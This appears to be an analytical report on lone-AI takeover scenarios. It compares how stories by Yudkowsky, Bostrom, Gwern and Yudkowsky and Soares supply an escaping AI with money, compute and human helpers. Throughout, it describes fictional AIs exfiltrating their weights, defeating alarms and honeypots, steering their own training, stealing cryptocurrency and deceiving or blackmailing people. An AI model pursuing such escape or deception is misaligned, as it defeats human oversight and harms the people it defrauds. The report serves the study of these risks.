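# Could an AI that starts with nothing take over? Money, hardware and helpers in lone-AI takeover scenarios

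## Takeover stories in which an AI starts with nothing

Many early arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could take over the world concern a single program running on one computer with an internet connection. The program has no money or legal standing, it owns no machines, and nobody works for it. This report uses the term *minimal-asset start* for this position, in which the AI has only its own intelligence and some channel to the world. Writers on AI risk have described how such a program might still become the most powerful actor on Earth. Critics reply that these writers take for granted much of what the program would need.

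In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger describe a takeover sequence drawn from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI of roughly human ability starts to improve itself, probably with its makers' help, and turns against them while it still runs on their machines. It escapes onto the internet and hides there, since it cannot yet win an open conflict. In hiding it keeps improving itself and gathers robots and other resources until it is strong enough to take control of the planet. In the fast version, a "hard takeoff", this takes weeks or months. A program that starts with no assets would have to acquire them while in hiding.

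### Basic terms

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly outperforms humans in nearly every field they care about. The definition covers only mental performance, so a superintelligence could have no money and run on someone else's computer.

The idea that machines could reach that level by their own efforts goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an *intelligence explosion*. The argument also assumes that the machine gets better at finding improvements at least as fast as they get harder to find. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic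 Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) acknowledged that the easiest improvements come first. They still expected rapid growth, partly because they thought the bottleneck was software rather than hardware. They thought that by the time someone wrote the right program, there might be a glut of computers on which to run many copies of it. But those computers would have owners, and a program with no money could not pay to use them.

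The program in the early stories is usually a *seed AI*, Yudkowsky's term for an AI that improves itself by rewriting its own source code without human help. It would probably start with minimal intelligence and reach or pass the human level over many rounds of rewriting, according to *Seed AI*, an entry on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this discussion took place. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued at length about whether one small program could outgrow everybody else in this way, and their debate is collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

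Today, a developer makes an AI model by training it on large amounts of data, which produces a file of learned numbers, the model's *weights*. Running the model somewhere else takes a copy of that file and *compute*, or processing capacity, especially the specialised chips (GPUs) on which large models run. A model becomes an *agent* when someone connects it to tools such as a web browser, a command line or a payment account and lets it act over many steps. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, point out that today's agents typically run on compute and tools that a human operator provides, so the operator's willingness to pay limits how long they run.

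*Decisive strategic advantage* is Bostrom's term for the lead that would complete a takeover. A participant in KatjaGrace's (2014) *Superintelligence 7*, a session of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gave its definition as technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". Whoever holds this advantage can defeat all opponents combined.

### What the AI would have to acquire

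An AI that has turned against its owner most urgently needs a computer that the owner cannot switch off. Setting up a working copy of itself on another computer is called *self-replication*. According to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), the copy needs the model's weights, the application code around them, and the software environment in which both run. An AI's *foothold* is the first computers, money or helpers that it controls independently of its developer.

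Unless it steals computers, an AI has to pay for them. An agent that pays its way has to cover the cost of running its model, its tools, rented servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. It also needs somewhere to hold its money. Banks want their customers to be legal persons, so Qu and colleagues suppose that an independent agent would use a cryptocurrency wallet, which anyone with its cryptographic key can control.

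Some tasks still require a human body or a legal identity. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky imagines AIs that recruit human allies through deception, blackmail, or promises of good treatment after the takeover. The allies rent servers and buy property. Because the property officially belongs to humans, the authorities would have trouble noticing what went on there.

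A program that can read the internet may still lack knowledge it needs, which is easy to overlook. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, distinguishes what a system can read with its initial access from what it could learn only by breaking in somewhere or doing experiments. The writer Kevin Kelly coined "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can substitute for experiments.

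Any AI also depends on power stations and chip factories, which human workers build and repair, and an AI that meant to do without humans would have to replace those workers. According to *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, the robotic infrastructure that replaced them would have to grow to a size comparable to the whole world economy. In their 2010 paper, Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote of superintelligent AIs "with access to pervasive data networks and autonomous robotics". They were describing what such AIs might do to the environment, not how they would rise, so the phrase is not a mistake. In a story about a minimal-asset start, however, those robots would be an *unlisted asset*, something the plot needs but the AI doesn't start with.

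Finally, the AI needs other people not to stop it, either because they do not know about it or because they tolerate it. Turchin and Denkenberger expect humans to search for an escaped AI, and list shutting down the internet, cutting off electricity and even nuclear strikes among the possible responses. The owners probably still have the original program and could use a second copy to hunt the first. Secrecy also becomes harder to keep as the AI grows, because people can overlook one rented server but would probably notice an industry of robots. Tolerance may be easier to get than secrecy. An AI that cooperates with its owners has no need to hide or fight, and Karnofsky adds that an AI base with enough destructive power might deter attack, as many small countries do now.

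Money, hardware and helpers each make the others easier to get, so it is not obvious in what order an AI could collect them. The AI needs money to rent a server, and a server that nobody shuts down to earn money. A human helper could solve both problems, but would want payment or a reason to help. The AI can escape this circle by *bootstrapping*, which means using a small first resource to get a larger one and repeating this until it no longer needs outside supply. A takeover story therefore has to explain where the first resource comes from and why the process does not stall while the AI's resources are still modest.

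### Whether intelligence can supply the rest

On one view, a sufficiently intelligent AI could acquire every other asset it needs. People get money, allies and machines largely by planning, inventing and talking to one another, so an AI that was far better at these things could get them too. Karnofsky summarises a list of abilities that Bostrom calls "cognitive superpowers": doing AI research, hacking, manipulating people, generating wealth, planning strategy and developing weapons. These would give an AI nearly all the assets it lacked. It could get computers by hacking, money through business and helpers through manipulation, and strategic planning would help it hide the takeover attempt until it was too late to stop. On this view, an AI need not excel at everything from the start, since it could use money to hire persuasive people or use its own persuasive skill to raise money.

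People who hold this position also think that abilities far beyond human level are possible. Yudkowsky and colleagues described humans as the first and "possibly dumbest" species able to produce a technological civilisation. If that is right, how hard it would be for humans to rise from a single networked computer is a poor guide to how hard it would be for a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares still take up the question "How can AI threaten us when it's stuck inside a computer?" in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, according to its online *Resources for Chapter 6*.

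The opposing view is that these stories work only because they already include the assets the AI is supposed to lack. Luuk argues for this by separating intelligence from knowledge and from control, which he defines as the set of actions a system can carry out with its permissions, tools and physical access. He then breaks a fast catastrophe into conditions that must all hold. A superintelligent system must exist. It must either know enough already or learn the rest quickly. It must quickly turn that knowledge into control over something able to do catastrophic damage. Its knowledge and control together must be enough to cause the catastrophe, and it must misuse them without delay. A story that focuses on how clever the AI is supports the first condition but not the others.

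Luuk concedes that the chain can hold where everything decisive is digital, because trial and error then runs at the speed of computers. He thinks it can also hold where a catastrophically powerful machine already exists behind a thin layer of authorisation. He accepts that an AI might talk people into helping it, but argues that a well-designed institution does not let one deceived employee hand over anything critical, since it requires a second person's approval or a physical key. A defender of the stories can answer that every complex system has a flaw somewhere and that a superintelligence would find it. Luuk treats this as an empirical question for each system, because the AI would have to find the flaw, get the access needed to use it, and act before anyone responds.

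The two positions are therefore closer than they look. Luuk agrees that a sufficiently intelligent system could exploit weaknesses in existing infrastructure if it had enough knowledge and access. His opponents think such a system would use its intelligence to get both. Much depends on how easily an AI could gain a first foothold today, and on how many of the barriers between that foothold and real power are as strong as the ones Luuk recommends.

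Karnofsky's main argument does not depend on an AI starting with almost nothing, so refuting stories that begin that way would not refute it. In his scenario, a company trains an AI that can do anything a person working remotely can do. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. On the estimates he uses, the computers that trained the system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The company would want to run them because their work would be profitable, so humans would supply the hardware, money and access.

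### Surviving, prospering and dominating

Discussions of AI takeover often mix up three claims: that an AI could survive on its own, that it could become rich or troublesome, and that it could dominate the world. Each has a different threshold and different evidence.

Qu and colleagues give the most exact account of survival. They describe four levels. At the lowest, a human sponsor pays for everything and can end the agent by stopping its process or revoking its credentials. An agent at the next level funds itself, which requires that

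$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{op}},$$

where $\mathbb{E}[R]$ is the revenue it can expect over some period and $C_{\text{op}}$ is its operating cost over the same period. Such an agent can still die with money in its wallet if its hosting company closes the one machine it runs on. At the level above, it spreads copies, and the condition for lasting is

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}},$$

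meaning that new working copies appear faster than people remove old ones. If administrators delete five copies a day, the agent has to establish more than five. An agent at the highest level can also revise its own methods when platforms change their rules or defenders adapt.

Some of what these stories describe has already happened in tests. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that AI agents broke into other computers and set up copies of themselves there. But Qu and colleagues found little evidence that agents could earn enough to support themselves over long periods in realistic conditions. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) judges that there are not yet any true "free agents", meaning AI systems that pursue their own goals without an assigned role.

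An AI could meet all the conditions for survival without having power over anyone else. It could remain a nuisance, which people may leave alone if removing it would take more effort than the harm justifies. A prospering AI would have a surplus, or at least the capacity to cause real damage. Turchin and Denkenberger give the example of ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Their example uses its takings to pay people to install it on more machines and to improve its code. It would be rich for malware and a serious problem for the police, but nowhere near controlling a state. *What if Agent-4 breaks out*, a comparison of fictional timelines in which AIs copy themselves across the cloud, likewise has uncontrolled copying begin in mid-2026 with AIs too limited to matter much, more than a year before a far more capable system escapes.

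Domination requires much more. The reading group on Bostrom's book discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano remarked that even this would leave the team with only a modest share of total output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Another participant objected that an AI would not need to outproduce everyone if it could overpower the armies that matter, or steal faster than others create. Christiano doubted that theft would favour the AI, because a firm that grew so large would be more likely to have its assets seized. The estimate also assumes a billion-dollar budget, which an AI that starts with almost nothing does not have.

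Recent writers on decisive strategic advantage mostly discuss states. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects passages in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, and Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, describe a nation whose AI leaves rival militaries helpless. A nation already has territory, an army and a treasury, and some authors doubt that even a nation would get so far ahead. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a one-step lead in AI capability may never be enough to dominate rivals. The leader might need to be fifteen steps ahead, and rivals can catch up by stealing the leader's model weights.

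So a test in which an agent copies itself to a new server is direct evidence about survival but hardly any evidence about domination, where the opponents include governments and other AIs of similar ability. Domination would not show that an AI could survive on its own either, because it could conceivably stay in its owners' service until it no longer needed them. Turchin and Denkenberger consider a fast takeover more likely from such an AI than from one that has escaped. But it would have its owners' money and machines from the beginning, so its success would not show that a program with neither could do the same.

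## How well-known stories get their first money, hardware and helpers

Yudkowsky has told the story of an AI's rise to power at least three times, alone in 2006 and 2008 and with Nate Soares in 2025. Between the last two, Bostrom outlined a general scheme for such a takeover, and the pseudonymous essayist Gwern wrote a short story about one. All of these writers take an AI from a computer to control of the physical world, which raises the questions of who pays, where the AI runs, and who does the manual work. They answer some of these questions in detail and skip others.

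### Mail-order proteins

The oldest of the five stories comes from *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophic risks. Yudkowsky (2006) had drafted the chapter by August 2006. The plot depends on proteins, the molecules that carry out most functions in living cells. A protein is a chain that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Anyone who could predict the folding could design proteins for a purpose and write out the DNA that codes for them.

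The AI first solves the protein folding problem. It then emails DNA sequences to online laboratories that make DNA and proteins to order and ship the results by courier, some of which advertised a turnaround of 72 hours. Next it finds at least one person on the internet whom it can pay, blackmail or fool into receiving the vials and mixing them under specified conditions. The mixture assembles itself into a crude protein machine that can take further instructions, perhaps as patterns of sound from a speaker attached to the beaker. The AI uses this machine to build better ones, and repeats the process until it has molecular nanotechnology, meaning machinery that builds things molecule by molecule. Yudkowsky guessed that this might take about a week. For an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person, a week is more than 19,000 years of thought, and he allowed that with so much time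 he might come up with a better plan.

In Yudkowsky's story, the AI starts with a very fast mind and an email account. He does not mention money, although laboratories charge for synthesis and couriers charge for delivery. He suggests that the AI could pay, blackmail or deceive a helper. Paying takes money, blackmail takes a secret that the victim badly wants to keep, and deception takes only a believable message. Deception is therefore the obvious choice for an AI that owns nothing, and a helper who was convinced enough might also pay the laboratory. One reader suggested telling people that the mixture is a good drug, since plenty of people already buy interesting chemicals online, mix them as instructed and swallow them. Such a customer would supply the money, the labor and a delivery address.

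The suggestion appeared under *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, a post on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supports Yudkowsky's work. After retelling the protein story, MIRI asked readers for others in which the AI had no solution to protein folding and no laboratory to write to. It wanted routes from an internet-connected computer to substantial physical resources, preferably with technology that ordinary scientists would expect within 15 years.

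Some readers disliked the exercise. One wanted a couple of pages of assumptions first, about the available technology, the AI's hardware and energy needs, and its motives. Without them, this reader wrote, the result was "an underpants gnomes kind of a story", after a cartoon joke about a business plan with its middle step missing. Another offered a parody set in 1920, in which an AI earns money by doing arithmetic over the telephone, outcompetes every human clerk and takes over the world. The parody's point is that a story can make an AI look unstoppable by giving it future technology and ignoring that other people's tools would improve too. That objection applies to the protein story, which depends almost entirely on one scientific breakthrough, but it is weaker than it looks because the plot needs the AI to be ahead of everyone else for only about a week.

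The parody does not address the other omissions. The helper needs suitable equipment and has to follow the instructions exactly, without asking anybody what the vials contain. The laboratory has to make whatever sequence arrives by email. The designs have to work even though the AI has had little or no chance to test them, and many critics doubt that they would. The largest omission is probably the computer. A mind that runs a million times faster than a human one needs hardware, and the owner of that hardware has to keep it running and pay for the electricity for a week without reading the outgoing mail.

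### A captive civilisation

Yudkowsky's second story, *That Alien Message* (2008), fills in some of this by putting humans in the AI's position. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars start to change brightness, one about every second, and the changes form a pattern. Over decades, scientists work out that the pattern is a series of images of another universe. Each image contains 4,194,304 bits and takes about a month and a half to arrive, and the next one comes ten years later. Yudkowsky mainly wants to show how much a clever enough observer could learn from very little data, and the takeover occupies only the last few paragraphs.

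After thousands of years, the humans see creatures with tentacles trying to teach them the word for "rock". They conclude that their universe is a simulation on the creatures' computer. They also conclude that the creatures are not very bright, so they pretend to be stupid too. They decide not to probe the simulation for bugs, in case they accidentally shut themselves down. A million years go by before the creatures explain how to reply.

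The escape then takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans. If an alien day is about as long as ours, the humans think roughly 60 billion times faster than their captors, compared with a million times in the 2006 story. The humans need about thirty of the aliens' minutes to learn their psychology and persuade them to provide internet access, and another five to work out the network protocols. They break into servers, where the only difficulty is making the break-in look innocent. They read a handful of alien physics papers and learn more from the experiments than the aliens did. Solving the alien equivalent of protein folding takes them about a century. They send laboratories orders that stay disguised until a captured server decodes them. Finally they find an "unsuspecting schmuck", tell this person a plausible story, hand over stolen digital money worth about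 a million dollars, and ask the person to mix some vials.

The first version doesn't explain how the prisoners get their money or their first computers outside captivity. In this one, they steal the money and get the computers by breaking in. The helper gets the equivalent of a million dollars for one small errand, despite believing the story.

But Yudkowsky gives his prisoners a great deal to begin with. Their captors pay to run an entire universe on their own hardware and never switch it off. The captors open the channel themselves and grant internet access after half an hour's persuasion. Apparently nobody checks what the simulation sends out. The thief must be able to spend the stolen money anonymously, and its owners must not raise the alarm within three days. The prisoners are also a whole species rather than a lone program, and a hundred million more people are born to staff the project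 before it can act on its plans.

The human prisoners' advantage is so large that other assets hardly matter. The aliens' greatest scientists might be equal to human undergraduates, and the humans have more than a hundred million years to prepare a response for each day the aliens work. Yudkowsky chose the size of this gap, so a reader can accept that it would be decisive and still doubt that a real AI would have anything like it when it needed its first server.

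### Bostrom's phases and superpowers

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is more general. It divides a takeover into four phases and names the abilities an AI would use to get through them, the "cognitive superpowers" that Karnofsky lists. *Superintelligence 8* (2014), an online reading group's session on the relevant chapter, summarises the phases and the abilities.

In the first phase of Bostrom's scenario, before what he calls criticality, researchers build a seed AI that gradually becomes more useful in improving itself. In the second phase, the AI does most of that work itself, and this sets off an intelligence explosion. It may also develop any superpowers it still lacks. The third phase is covert. The AI works out a robust long-term plan, hides its intentions from its programmers so they do not shut it down, and escapes their control if it has to. In the fourth phase, it is strong enough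 to stop hiding, and it may begin by killing the humans so nobody can oppose it.

Most of the six superpowers would get the AI an asset it lacks. Hacking and social manipulation would also help it escape human control, and technology research would provide surveillance and space transport as well as weapons.

Bostrom counts an ability as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of global civilisation. An AI that hacked better than any criminal gang would not have the hacking superpower unless it also outdid all the other hackers and security teams on Earth combined. An AI with even one superpower would therefore already be in a very strong position, and it could use that one to gain others. The reading group's example is an AI that uses its excellent AI research skills to give itself social skills. An AI that was best at hacking could similarly steal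 computers and use them to do research on itself.

A poor AI would still have to get its first superpower. In Bostrom's account, it does so in the first two phases, inside a research project. The project pays for the chips and electricity, and its staff do the early work of improving the AI. This support lasts through an entire intelligence explosion, before the AI first acts against its makers. The AI needs stolen money and hired helpers only later, when it is already strongly superintelligent and could get them easily.

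Bostrom states some of his other conditions openly. He concludes that a superintelligence could reshape the world as it liked, at least if it has no intellectual peers and humans have not arranged effective safety measures beforehand. He also describes a threshold of ability above which an agent could eventually take over much of the accessible universe. The threshold appears to be low, and human intelligence may be enough to pass it. But it applies to a *singleton* (an internally coordinated agent with no opponents) that is patient and careful about risks to its own survival. An AI hiding on a rented server has many opponents, so passing this threshold would not show whether it could win.

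The computer scientist Ernest Davis criticized an earlier step in the chapter's argument, in a review that the reading group quotes. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans an enormous gain in power over other animals. Davis replied that a much larger increase earlier in evolution had no such effect. Bostrom compares a superintelligence's relation to us with a human's relation to a mouse, and Davis asked whether it might be more like an elephant's relation to a mouse. In the group's discussion, one participant added that humans 20,000 years ago had capabilities closer to a chimpanzee's than to a modern person's, and that most of our power comes from accumulated culture. Another pointed out that Stone Age people had already spread over the planet, which chimpanzees never did.

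If culture matters that much, the conclusion for an AI is less clear than Davis's comparison suggests. A program that can read most of what people have written starts with a large part of that culture, but without the institutions, tools and trained colleagues people use to apply it.

### Clippy's first week

The fourth story, *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (Gwern, 2022), is set in a recognisable industrial laboratory and tries to describe a fast takeover using only effects that researchers had already seen in neural networks. A researcher at a fictional technology giant starts an overnight experiment on a cluster of 4,096 specialised chips and goes out. The run is just small enough to avoid an international reporting rule, so no ethics board looks at it. The system trains on games and text, and on live websites because the company wants agents that can cope with the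 real web. At around three in the morning, when nobody is watching the logs, its abilities jump. It has read about a fictional AI called Clippy that turns the world into paperclips, begins to suspect that it is Clippy, and starts to act as Clippy would.

One of the sites Clippy visits has a badly written web form. Clippy breaks into the server behind the form and copies out its own 50 terabytes of weights. This does not set off the company's tripwires, because the file is small by the company's standards. Clippy is now on somebody's cloud machine, and Gwern writes that "The owner won't notice." It runs very slowly there, as if on a laptop, until it downloads standard hacking tools and spreads to other machines.

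At this point Clippy cannot tell whether anyone has noticed its escape. Hiding for years would be safer if nobody has, but if somebody has, its only copy could be shut down at any moment, so it hurries.

Clippy gets money within a day or so by finding an arithmetic flaw in a new cryptocurrency with a market value of a few billion dollars. It creates extra coins, sells them and launders the proceeds. The currency's developers discover the flaw the next day, after Clippy has cashed out. Clippy spends the money on every cloud computer it can get, through ordinary providers, resellers and human intermediaries. It gets past identity checks with credentials stolen from infected computers, and it pays some users to infect their own. When a cloud company limits how much a new customer can rent, Clippy asks for a higher limit and, if necessary, joins a video call with a synthetic face. By Sunday it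 is spending $50 million an hour out of several hundred million dollars, which would last less than a day.

Clippy, the AI in Gwern's story, needs the rented computers only until it finds something better. It searches software for flaws and finds one in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs a huge number of devices. It uses the flaw to take over machines and, after discarding the weak ones, controls about a billion, whose owners pay for the hardware and electricity. When money runs short, it tricks employees of a game company into giving it access to another half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency. It considers working honestly, as an outsourcing firm or a stock trader, but decides that would take too long.

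A reader had proposed much the same route under the MIRI request. In that version, the AI tries a published security flaw on as many targets as it can and searches each captured computer for passwords and signing keys. Eventually it reaches a developer's workstation at a large software company and sends out an update that gives it control of every computer that installs the update. Neither version needs anyone to mix chemicals at the start. Clippy's first helpers are a sales representative who thinks the customer is genuine and people who will infect their own computers for a fee, and apparently none of them knows they are dealing with an AI.

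Gwern wrote most of Clippy's lucky breaks openly into the plot. The researcher is asleep. No auditor is there to ask why a nearly perfect system scored zero on one oddly long task. The first server has an inattentive owner and enough free disk space. Exchanges pay out hundreds of millions of dollars over a weekend, and cloud companies have enough capacity to sell for that money. There is a flaw that gives access to a billion usable machines, and Clippy finds it before its money runs out. Each of these is believable alone, but the plot needs nearly all of them within a few days.

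Humans also have chances to stop Clippy later. On Monday, a government AI called LevAIthan works out what is happening and tells its overseers to press the emergency button. The middle managers who read the message lack the authority to press it, so they rerun the analysis to rule out a false alarm, and Clippy destroys the facility while they do so.

### Sable

Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, runs on far more hardware than Clippy's 4,096 chips. It belongs to a company called Galvanic, which tests it overnight on hard mathematical problems. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the book's figures for this run. Sable uses 200,000 GPUs for sixteen hours and thinks in vectors, or lists of numbers, at a hundred per second on each GPU, for a total of over a trillion vectors. If each were worth one English word, a person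 would need fourteen thousand years to think them all.

In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they wanted to give Sable a challenge, so that readers would not attribute its success to cynicism about AI companies. Galvanic uses AI supervisors and honeypots, which are traps that look like opportunities to misbehave, and gives Sable no direct internet access during the run. But Sable's way of thinking changes so much overnight that the alarms no longer detect thoughts of escape. Sable also knows that Galvanic will train it on its answers the next day. It repeats certain thoughts while solving some of the problems, so that the training will strengthen them in every future copy. It decides not to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture still unproven when the book came out, because that would attract too much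 attention.

Days later Galvanic sells access to corporate customers, whose employees start running copies of Sable inside company networks. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the copies recognise one another and begin to coordinate. Sable steals its own weights, an eight-terabyte file, by hacking, using corporate spies or hiding the data in legitimate file transfers. It then gets 2,000 GPUs through some mixture of cryptocurrency theft, bank fraud, blackmail and diverting capacity from existing data centres. One copy runs on them continuously, unmonitored, and directs the rest.

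That first independent base is one per cent the size of the cluster on which Sable spent its night of mathematics. Sable still uses its developer, Galvanic, to grow. It breaks into the company and replaces the weights of Sable-mini, a smaller model that Galvanic is about to release to the public, with a version of its own design. Over the next two months the copies gather money and helpers by befriending isolated people, running scams, and doing freelance work after passing job interviews with AI-generated video. Human proxies front their social media accounts, and an intermediary keeps some advanced robots for them in a remote barn. The copies also try to gain access to biological laboratories by bribing researchers and funding questionable foreign labs.

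Three months later Sable's main concern is rival AIs. It sabotages other companies, but it cannot reach military laboratories, so it arranges the release of an engineered virus. The virus gives people cancer, and the world turns every GPU over to running Sable-mini, which designs the cures. A tenth of humanity dies within six months, and robots take over the work of the dead. Sable does not become superintelligent until three years after it left the laboratory, because at first it cannot improve itself safely. Further training might change its goals, so it faces the same problem with its successors that Galvanic had with Sable.

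The order is therefore almost the reverse of Bostrom's, in which the AI first becomes superintelligent, at its makers' expense, and then gets money, machines and helpers. Sable has all three, and most of the world's computing power, long before it is superintelligent.

Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Part II* that the scenario "isn't a prediction", and that a few individually plausible choices are enough to make any one path unlikely. They offer several options at many steps because they think nearly every path leads to the same end. In *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?* they write that they aimed for an especially slow and comprehensible version, and that the AI could plausibly have gone straight from the overnight run to superintelligence. In *Why did you pick this setup?* they say that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book, and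 that readers who find the story unconvincing should write their own in equal detail.

Sable could get 2,000 GPUs in four ways: cryptocurrency theft, bank fraud, blackmail or diverted capacity. Offering several options is a reasonable reply to someone who finds any one of them implausible, but all four require Sable to run a large cluster for months without anyone tracing it. If that were hard, all four would fail. The story also has no other AI as capable as Sable, which *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls partly a matter of realism. As a result, no equally capable system is searching its own customers' networks for Sable.

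A video retelling in March 2026 made Sable more like present-day AI. *New Video* (Messinger and Floyd, 2026) announced it for AI in Context, a YouTube channel run by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. In the video, Sable reasons in tokens, the fragments of text that language models produce, and has no human-like long-term memory. It runs as many separate copies instead of one mind spread over 200,000 GPUs. AI in Context said it made such changes to fit the story and the book's arguments into 40 minutes, and to show that more capable versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough, without any new kind of AI.

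One of the video's changes to the book affects Sable's assets as well as its abilities. In the book, Sable can only influence the training that Galvanic carries out, but in the video it retrains itself, which requires permission to alter its own weights and computers to train on. The makers removed some of the book's technical speculation but gave the AI more access in this one place.

### The assets that recur

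The table breaks down the five stories by asset. For Gwern's story, the last column lists things that the plot mentions but Clippy does not own or control.

| Story | What the AI starts with | First money | First computers of its own | First human helper | What else the plot needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail-order proteins (2006) | A very fast mind and email | Not explained | None; it stays where it is | One person whom it pays, blackmails or fools | A laboratory that fills any order, payment for it, and an owner who does not look for a week |
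| *That Alien Message* (2008) | A whole civilisation, its captors' hardware and a channel to them | Stolen digital money worth about $1 million | Servers it breaks into | One deceived person | Captors who grant internet access and do not check the traffic |
| *Superintelligence* (2014) | A place in a funded research project | Business or theft | Hacked machines | Anyone it can manipulate | A budget that lasts through the intelligence explosion |
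| *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) | 4,096 chips for a night and live web access | Several hundred million dollars from a cryptocurrency flaw | One cloud machine, then rented capacity, then about a billion devices | People who infect their own computers for pay; cloud sales staff | A sleeping researcher, spare capacity on sale at a weekend, and a flaw in a billion machines |
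| Sable (2025) | 200,000 GPUs for sixteen hours, then customers' networks | Theft, fraud or blackmail, later scams and freelance pay | 2,000 GPUs | Proxies, isolated people and bribed researchers | Customers who pay to run it, and no rival AI of equal ability |

Several of the needs in the last columns come up repeatedly. One is a supplier that does little checking, such as a laboratory that makes any DNA sequence it receives by email, or a cloud company that accepts a face on a video call as proof of identity. Another is spare compute that someone else has bought and left unused or unguarded. A third is money that the AI can spend without giving a name. Captive humans steal it in Yudkowsky's story, while the AI in Gwern's story steals cryptocurrency, which it can hold without a bank account. The AI in the protein story does not need anonymous money if the person it dupes pays the bill, but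 that person must then be more trusting.

The fourth is that nobody is watching, or that nobody who is watching acts in time. All five stories depend on this, and their writers have handled it with increasing care. In 2006 Yudkowsky did not mention the AI's owners. Bostrom gave his AI a reason and a plan for deceiving its programmers. In Gwern's story, the researcher is asleep and the managers hesitate. Yudkowsky and Soares gave Galvanic working alarms and explained why the alarms failed, so a reader who disagrees can dispute a particular step.

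These needs also depend on one another, so a single precaution could deny an AI more than one of them. Anonymous money buys computers only if a supplier accepts it, and spare machines are useful only while their owners don't notice the AI using them. If cloud companies insisted on meeting large new customers in person, for example, Clippy could not spend its fortune on compute in time, and would have to find the flaw in the Linux kernel with the few machines it had already hacked.

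The AIs in later stories tend to start with more, although the increase has not been steady. Yudkowsky's first AI had a mind and an email account. Bostrom's had a research project behind it, Gwern's had a night on a technology giant's chips, and Sable had 200,000 GPUs and then paying customers all over the world. *That Alien Message* is the exception, since its prisoners live on a computer that simulates a universe, by far the most hardware in the five stories. That hardware is easy to overlook because nobody in the story has to pay for it. Part of the change since 2006 may therefore come from later authors including costs that earlier ones left out.

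The pace has changed too. The protein story takes about a week, and the aliens lose in three days. Clippy also cripples human civilisation within its first week, but it needs a billion computers to do so. Sable's takeover takes three years.

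## Why the stories start from nothing, and whether the argument works

A chess player who can beat you without a queen can also beat you with one. This is an *a fortiori* argument, which establishes something for a hard case and extends it to easier ones. It explains why a writer might give an AI an email account and nothing else. If the AI could win from there, it could surely win with a data centre behind it. Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

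1. An AI with only its own intelligence and an internet connection could take over the world.
2. Real AI systems will start with at least that much.
3. Having more than that would not make takeover harder.
4. Therefore, real AI systems could take over the world.

The argument concerns only what an AI could do. Whether it would want to is a separate matter.

Yudkowsky comes closest to arguing this way. He holds that a sufficiently powerful mind with any reasonable channel to the world could easily gain overwhelming capabilities that didn't depend on human infrastructure. He treats the protein story as a lower bound, because a mind much better than his would find a plan at least as good as his. This is also an a fortiori argument, but it compares plans rather than starting assets. Someone could agree that a superintelligence would improve on Yudkowsky's plan and still doubt that any plan would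 work for an AI starting with only an email account.

MIRI treated the claim about an internet connection as still needing support. In its *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, it welcomed even partial routes to physical resources, such as a way to take control of a self-driving car.

Yudkowsky and Soares present Sable only as an illustration. On the website for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they sketch three other ways such a story could begin. In one, a breakthrough in long-term memory or in learning from data produces far more general AIs. In another, progress stalls for years until researchers find a better algorithm. In the third, there is no breakthrough. AIs spread gradually through the economy while people patch their misbehaviour, until the AIs could cut humans out if they coordinated. No AI in that version starts from nothing, so the book's case does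 not depend on that kind of start.

Sable does have a handicap, though. Clara Collier's *More Was Possible* (2025), a review in the magazine Asterisk, called an intelligence explosion essential to the book's case. Max Harms replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately wrote about an AI that cannot improve itself much, to show that their argument works without one. The protein story follows the same kind of reasoning with a different handicap, since its AI has almost no assets but thinks extremely fast. Sable's abilities are much less extraordinary, but it starts on a huge cluster. Even if both stories were convincing, they would not show that an AI short of both ability and assets could win.

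### Assets that come with an owner

Real systems easily meet the requirement for an internet connection, because operators often give their agents a browser. Companies also train the largest models on tens of thousands of GPUs.

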